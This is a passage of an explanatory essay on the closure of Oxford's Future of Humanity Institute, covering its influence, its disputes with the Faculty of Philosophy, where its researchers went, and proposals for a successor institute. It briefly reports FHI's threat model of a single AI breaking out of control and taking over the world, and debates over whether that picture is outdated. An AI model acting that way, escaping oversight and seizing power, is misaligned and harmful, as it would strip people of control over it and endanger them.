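Another is the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people can each act alone in a way that affects everybody, and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of whether the action would do good. If the action is harmful, most of them will probably see that, but it will happen if even one person misjudges it. If each independently has a 10% chance of misjudging it, the chance that somebody acts is 1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup> for *n* people, which is about 41% for five people and 65% for ten. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position defer somewhat to the group, for example by acting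 only if most of the others agree. A scientist deciding whether to publish an information hazard is in this position if colleagues elsewhere have made the same discovery.

These ideas are good and fairly simple. A list of them is better evidence that FHI was influential than that it was right, and Moorhouse was a former employee writing a tribute. Seth Baum, who works at a separate think tank on catastrophic risk, is more detached. He told Ough that FHI's picture of a single AI breaking out and taking over the world looked outdated, because AI seemed to be developing as many systems. He thought it "a little harsh" to call this a mistake, and said the picture might yet look correct again. He also rated FHI above famous commentators such as Stephen Hawking and Steven Pinker, who had written about humanity's fate without deep expertise in the subject.

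Ough also considers whether FHI's influence did harm. Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on AI risk. Ough raises the possibility that Altman and other chief executives might have been less aware of the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. Bostrom told Ough that it was too early to say whether FHI had been good or bad. Ough thinks that AI governance would have emerged without FHI, but later and with fewer capable people.

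The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wrote a tribute to FHI on 19 April 2024. He had visited the institute only twice, in 2012 and 2016, but said its work had been at the front of his mind for more than a decade. He took "RIP" out of his headline because he did not want FHI's people and ideas to rest.

Häggström, a warm admirer of FHI, also offered a guess about the closure that placed part of the cause in the institute's own attitudes. He said he had no inside knowledge and based the guess mostly on introspection, since he counts himself an "FHI kind of person". To such a person, lowering the probability of doom by one part in a million is obviously urgent. (With eight billion people alive, that is worth 8,000 lives in expectation, before counting future generations.) Justifying the work by ordinary academic measures can seem almost perverse to such a person, who may then start to ignore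 some of academia's rituals. If nobody intervenes, relations with the rest of the university decline and eventually collapse. His guess fits what Sandberg and Ó hÉigeartaigh reported from the inside.

### Who lent prestige to whom

Other admirers could not see why Oxford would close FHI. Richard Chappell, a philosopher, wrote in the forum thread that a ban on fundraising sounded "extremely unusual", and wondered whether the university had hurt its own finances for the sake of academic politics. A commenter, Hamish McDoodles, asked why FHI had needed to manage its relationship with Oxford, since it brought the university prestige and money. Another commenter, Rebecca, was confused by this and suggested that FHI had instead gained prestige from Oxford.

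Linch, another commenter, replied that the world will forget most academic philosophy, even from the best universities, and that FHI's work might well be an exception. Rebecca answered that influence differs from prestige, because people can use an idea without knowing who thought of it, and a polarising figure can influence powerful people who would rather not mention him. Linch thought that influence more or less becomes prestige with time. Arepo, another commenter, looked at Moorhouse's list as a philosophy faculty might and saw rather few papers for nearly two decades. Someone else suggested that FHI had initially gained prestige from Oxford and would later give back more than it had received.

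The last suggestion seems about right, and helps explain why the two sides saw the bargain so differently. In 2005 Oxford's name greatly helped an unknown group with a strange name. Any benefit to Oxford in return would come slowly and go mostly to the university as a whole, while the Faculty had to process the contracts. Even Linch accepted that the Faculty might have acted reasonably by university standards. The explanation fits less well with FHI's fundraising, which included the largest donation in the Faculty's history.

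### The quality of the work and the reason for the closure

Many commentators inferred Oxford's reasons from their own opinion of the research. Drezner thought longtermism was flawed and guessed that others had come to see its flaws. Some admirers thought the work was brilliant and suspected jealousy. But whether a university keeps an institute can depend on how much trouble it is to run rather than how good its research is. Ó hÉigeartaigh credited Bostrom with protecting FHI's intellectual integrity but still blamed him most for the outcome.

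The quality of the research could explain the closure only if the people who made the decision thought poorly of it and acted on that opinion. Oxford praised FHI's contribution in public, though it would probably have done so in any case. The best evidence of a low opinion comes from an academic in another department, who told Ough of an impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for it". This remark is second-hand and leaves unclear whether the philosophers had read much of the work. If it is true, it may explain why nobody in the Faculty is known to have fought for FHI, but it does not explain the timing, because the Faculty had housed FHI for fifteen years before it imposed the freeze.

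## Where the researchers and the work went

Most people who had worked at FHI had left by April 2024, so the closure displaced only a small group. Some had moved on before the hiring freeze, as researchers on short contracts usually do. Others left during it, and FHI mostly could not replace them.

### Before the freeze

FHI expected to lose people and subjects. Sandberg compares it to a greenhouse. Staff would pick a neglected topic, show that progress on it was possible, draw in bright people, then let the topic go and start on another.

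Several projects left in this way. In 2006 FHI staff helped start Overcoming Bias, a group blog on rationality that gave rise to LessWrong and later became the economist Robin Hanson's personal blog. A programme on future technology began in 2011, and two of its researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, found a new way to estimate which jobs machines might take over. It produced the figure of 47%, which has been widely quoted and, Sandberg says, widely misunderstood. That research moved to a new programme at the Oxford Martin School, and the insurance work for Amlin went to Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. FHI's work could therefore continue elsewhere in the university, at least when the subject was fairly conventional.

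Jan Leike is probably the best-known researcher who left early. After his time at FHI, he helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards the answers people prefer when comparing them. Ough notes that every major large language model now depends on this method. Leike became head of alignment at OpenAI and had moved to Anthropic by late 2024. Ough does not say when Leike left FHI, but the best-known early paper on the method appeared in 2017, three years before the freeze.

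FHI would probably have lost people like Leike to AI companies whatever the Faculty did, since Oxford's pay scales could not match theirs. The same must be true of some who left after 2020, so the freeze does not explain every later departure.

### During the freeze

The largest departure was GovAI. Allan Dafoe had joined in 2017 to set up a programme on AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and agreements that might keep powerful AI under control. In 2018 Dafoe published a research agenda for the field, and Jeffrey Ding disputed several common beliefs about China's competition with the United States in a report on China's AI capabilities.

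In 2021 the team left Oxford and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Sandberg says it left to escape restrictions imposed by the Faculty's administration. He is not neutral, but his explanation is plausible because a team that wanted to grow had little reason to stay where it could not hire. He ranks GovAI among the leading institutions in its field, and Ough thinks it has influenced how society manages AI.

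GovAI's exit must account for a good part of FHI's shrinkage by 2022, but the researchers continued the same work elsewhere, so FHI lost more than the field did.

The move also shows that leaving Oxford was practical for at least one team. GovAI gave up the university's name, which FHI's senior staff were reluctant to do, and apparently did well. The comparison is not quite fair to FHI's staff, though, because donors can see the point of an AI policy think tank more easily than that of an institute that also took up speculative questions, such as Sandberg's about what music would be like if time had more than one dimension.

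Jan Kulveit, who had led the Covid forecasting project, stayed until 2023. The timing is less clear for some of the others:

- Owain Evans, an AI alignment researcher, worked with two of FHI's research scholars on a test of whether language models answer truthfully. It came out in 2021, so he probably left during the freeze.
- Robert Long led the programme on digital minds, which began in FHI's final years. He was also one of the main contributors to a 2023 paper that took neuroscientific theories of consciousness and checked existing AI systems against them.
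- The biosecurity team was at work in early 2020, when it warned colleagues to prepare for working from home, and it went on studying the pandemic after that. When its members left is uncertain.

Sandberg says FHI lost lead researchers because of the freeze and, above all, a promising group of junior ones. He adds that they have "gone on to great things" and helped to build a network of new nonprofits. Ough counts dozens of FHI alumni at the leading AI companies, in think tanks and in government agencies. Their moves have been good for them and the subjects they study but were bad for FHI, which had relied on its junior programmes to find people it might want to keep.

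### Those who stayed to the end

Bostrom, Sandberg and Ord were still at FHI when it closed, along with Lewis Hammond, the AI researcher who heard the news from an IT worker, and Eric Drexler, an engineer famous for his early ideas about nanotechnology. After they moved out of Trajan House, the university forbade the building's other occupants to use the empty room.

Bostrom left academia. Ough interviewed him in 2024, while Bostrom was promoting *Deep Utopia*, a book about what people would do with themselves if the development of superintelligent AI went well. Bostrom said he was enjoying being "a free man" and had had enough of academia. He planned to keep working in the same field, but thought shorter projects made more sense than books, which take years to write, because very capable AI might arrive soon.

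After the closure, Bostrom's website listed him as principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. Macrostrategy is his word for the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term future. The initiative was registered as a company in August 2023, the month Oxford cleared him and some months before the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts. Its director, Toby Newberry, had spent several years at FHI or GPI. Somebody close to Bostrom may therefore have been preparing for work outside Oxford before the final decision, although registering a company is cheap and involves little commitment.

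Bostrom also wrote on the website that FHI had "basically served out its purpose", because many more people now supported the kind of work it existed to do. He may have written this partly to console himself. His argument is more persuasive for AI safety and AI governance, which have plenty of other employers, than for FHI's stranger subjects.

Sandberg kept his home in Oxford but began to work more in Stockholm, at the Institute for Futures Studies, which is academic but does not belong to a university. He joined its new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, he wrote that he hoped Mimir could become something like FHI for northern Europe. He also doubted whether modern universities were the best place for the research he wanted to do, given how they evaluate it.

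In his long-promised book, *Grand Futures*, Sandberg tries to work out the physical limits on what an advanced civilisation could achieve. The research behind it covers how much matter and energy would remain within reach as the universe expands, and whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the very long run. Sandberg called the book unpublished in April 2024. In November 2024, Ough described it as coming soon, and he did so again in his own book in 2025.

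By late 2024, according to Ough, Ord was still at Oxford, working on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School. By 2025 he was also part of Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. William MacAskill and Ord's former assistant, Fin Moorhouse, also work there. Forethought is in Oxford but has no affiliation with the university, and it seems to be the closest FHI's former staff have come to regrouping.

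Drexler, who had been a senior researcher at FHI, continued to work on AI governance and strategy. In a 2019 report for the institute, he had argued that advanced AI need not be a single agent with its own goals, and that companies would more likely build many separate services. This somewhat weakens Seth Baum's criticism that FHI's picture of one AI taking over the world had become outdated.

FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 as one of its first technical AI safety researchers. It is unclear whether he stayed until the institute closed. Ough includes him among the researchers whom Oxford's bureaucracy dispersed, but doesn't say when he left. By late 2024 he was chief mathematician of a start-up he had co-founded, which was trying to develop fundamentally safe AI.

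Ord's post at the Martin School fits Oxford's prediction that researchers elsewhere in the university would continue the work. But Bostrom, Armstrong, GovAI and Forethought all ended up outside the university, and much of Sandberg's work moved to Sweden.

### The Human-Centered AI Lab

When Oxford announced the Faculty's new Human-Centered AI Lab, it promised "a vibrant community for big-picture thinking" about a future in which AI helps people to flourish. Ough thinks this sounds much like FHI, except that the lab has different staff and defers much more to classical philosophy. He writes that "we can assume" the university designed the lab as a replacement.

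Ough infers that the Faculty's new AI lab replaced FHI, but he quotes nobody at Oxford who confirms it. The timing gives his inference some support. The announcement came within four months of the closure, and universities rarely set up a laboratory that quickly, so the planning probably overlapped with FHI's last year. However, it would also have overlapped if someone in the Faculty had thought of the lab independently. The lab's remit is also narrower, since FHI studied pandemics, nuclear war and extraterrestrial life as well as AI. The lab may have replaced FHI in the sense that the Faculty preferred its way of studying AI, but that doesn't mean the Faculty closed FHI to make room for it.

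### Advice on starting another FHI

The Final Report ends with advice for anyone who wants to found a similar institute. Sandberg recommends finding excellent people and letting them get on with the research, tolerating eccentrics, and holding very few planning meetings. Most meetings at FHI were for discussing ideas. He thinks long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a very large grant. He would also hire operations staff who are curious about the research, and find friendly "local translators" who can explain the institute to its host.

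Some of this advice conflicts. Sandberg lists organisational politics among the things FHI played down, but the same list warns founders not to ignore institutional politics. He includes minimal structure among the reasons FHI became what it was, then admits that it sometimes backfired. Someone who copied FHI's habits would therefore copy some of what went wrong. A founder should probably protect researchers from administration while making sure that someone competent is doing it.

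The most disputed recommendation is to use short renewable contracts. Sandberg thinks that renewing only a minority of them favored people who loved the work over careerists. In the forum thread on the report, Richard Chappell accepted such contracts for trying out junior researchers. But he pointed out that they also shut out mid-career academics, especially those with families, who would never leave a permanent post for a temporary one, though this reluctance need not make them careerists in the bad sense.

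Chappell's objection seems right, and Sandberg partly concedes it. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* he admits that the contracts were not great for people's careers and "really bit us once we could not hire". His main reason for them, the difficulty of dismissing anyone at Oxford, was also specific to the university. Another commenter in the thread suggested starting a new institute outside a university, where it could dismiss people who did not work out and give the rest more security.

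An unnamed member of FHI gave a more pessimistic answer in the Final Report, writing that the "secret sauce" was a few rare people and a particular intellectual culture, and that a manager who copied the organisational structure would only be imitating FHI's outward form. This is hard to test with one institute. If it is true, who joins matters much more than most of the advice about contracts and meetings.

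### "FHI of the West"

Oliver Habryka, who had defended Bostrom's independence in the argument with Ó hÉigeartaigh, made the most direct attempt at a successor. Within days of the closure, he posted *Express interest in an “FHI of the West”* (2024), asking who would join or fund a new institute in Berkeley, California. It would belong to Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, which already had a campus there. Habryka had heard about the freeze privately and, for a year or two, had expected FHI to end.

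He claimed that researchers no longer had a place to think about humanity's future in an open-ended way, work closely together and get operational support. That was an exaggeration in April 2024, when GPI was still open in the same Faculty. He was fairly confident he could raise the money and run the institute. He was mainly unsure whether enough great researchers would want to work with him, and he admitted that Bostrom was a better researcher than anyone at Lightcone.

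A former FHI researcher, apparently Owen Cotton-Barratt (another commenter calls him Owen), replied that circumstances had changed. He said that FHI had for years been one of the only places where people could seriously discuss these subjects, and that it had also benefited from Oxford's respectability. A newcomer in Berkeley, he said, would have neither advantage. He also thought Bostrom's taste had mattered a great deal, because Bostrom moved seminars past unimportant points, turned away people who would have added only a little, and attracted visitors who wanted to talk to him.

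He advised recruiting a few research leaders first and limiting the length of early stays rather than the number of people. Lightcone could invite excellent people for a week or two, then offer paid visits of one to three months, and set up a permanent group only if those went well.

Cotton-Barratt also compared FHI with Constellation, a shared workplace in Berkeley for people who work on AI safety. He guessed that if someone brought a model of how aliens might build advanced AI to Constellation, people would chat about it for fifteen minutes over lunch and go back to work. At FHI, four people might spend three hours at a whiteboard, and one would offer to draft a paper. Someone who worked at Constellation replied that most people there had jobs to do, whereas FHI had paid its researchers to follow their own interests. Cotton-Barratt agreed that this mattered, but thought it did so mainly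 through the culture that such jobs create. A new FHI would need money for research with no obvious use, which donors may find harder to justify than AI safety.

Another reader of *Express interest in an “FHI of the West”* supported the idea of more places for FHI-style thinking but disliked the name, because Lightcone's intellectual tradition came from Berkeley and had often been at odds with FHI's. Habryka agreed at once and said he would drop the name before any launch. It was a joke about universities that call themselves the Harvard of somewhere else.

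Six months later, discussion of the plan had died down and no funder had announced support. A manager at one effective altruist fund said the fund had not ruled out such a project but had received no strong application for one. Another person doubted the fund was suitable, since the institute might cost seven figures a year. In its 2024 fundraising appeal, Lightcone still listed the project among the things it would like to build slowly if it had the time and money. A later commenter thought this was happening piecemeal, as the Berkeley campus by then had several resident scholars and had hosted visiting writers, an arrangement much closer to Cotton-Barratt's suggestion than to a new institute.
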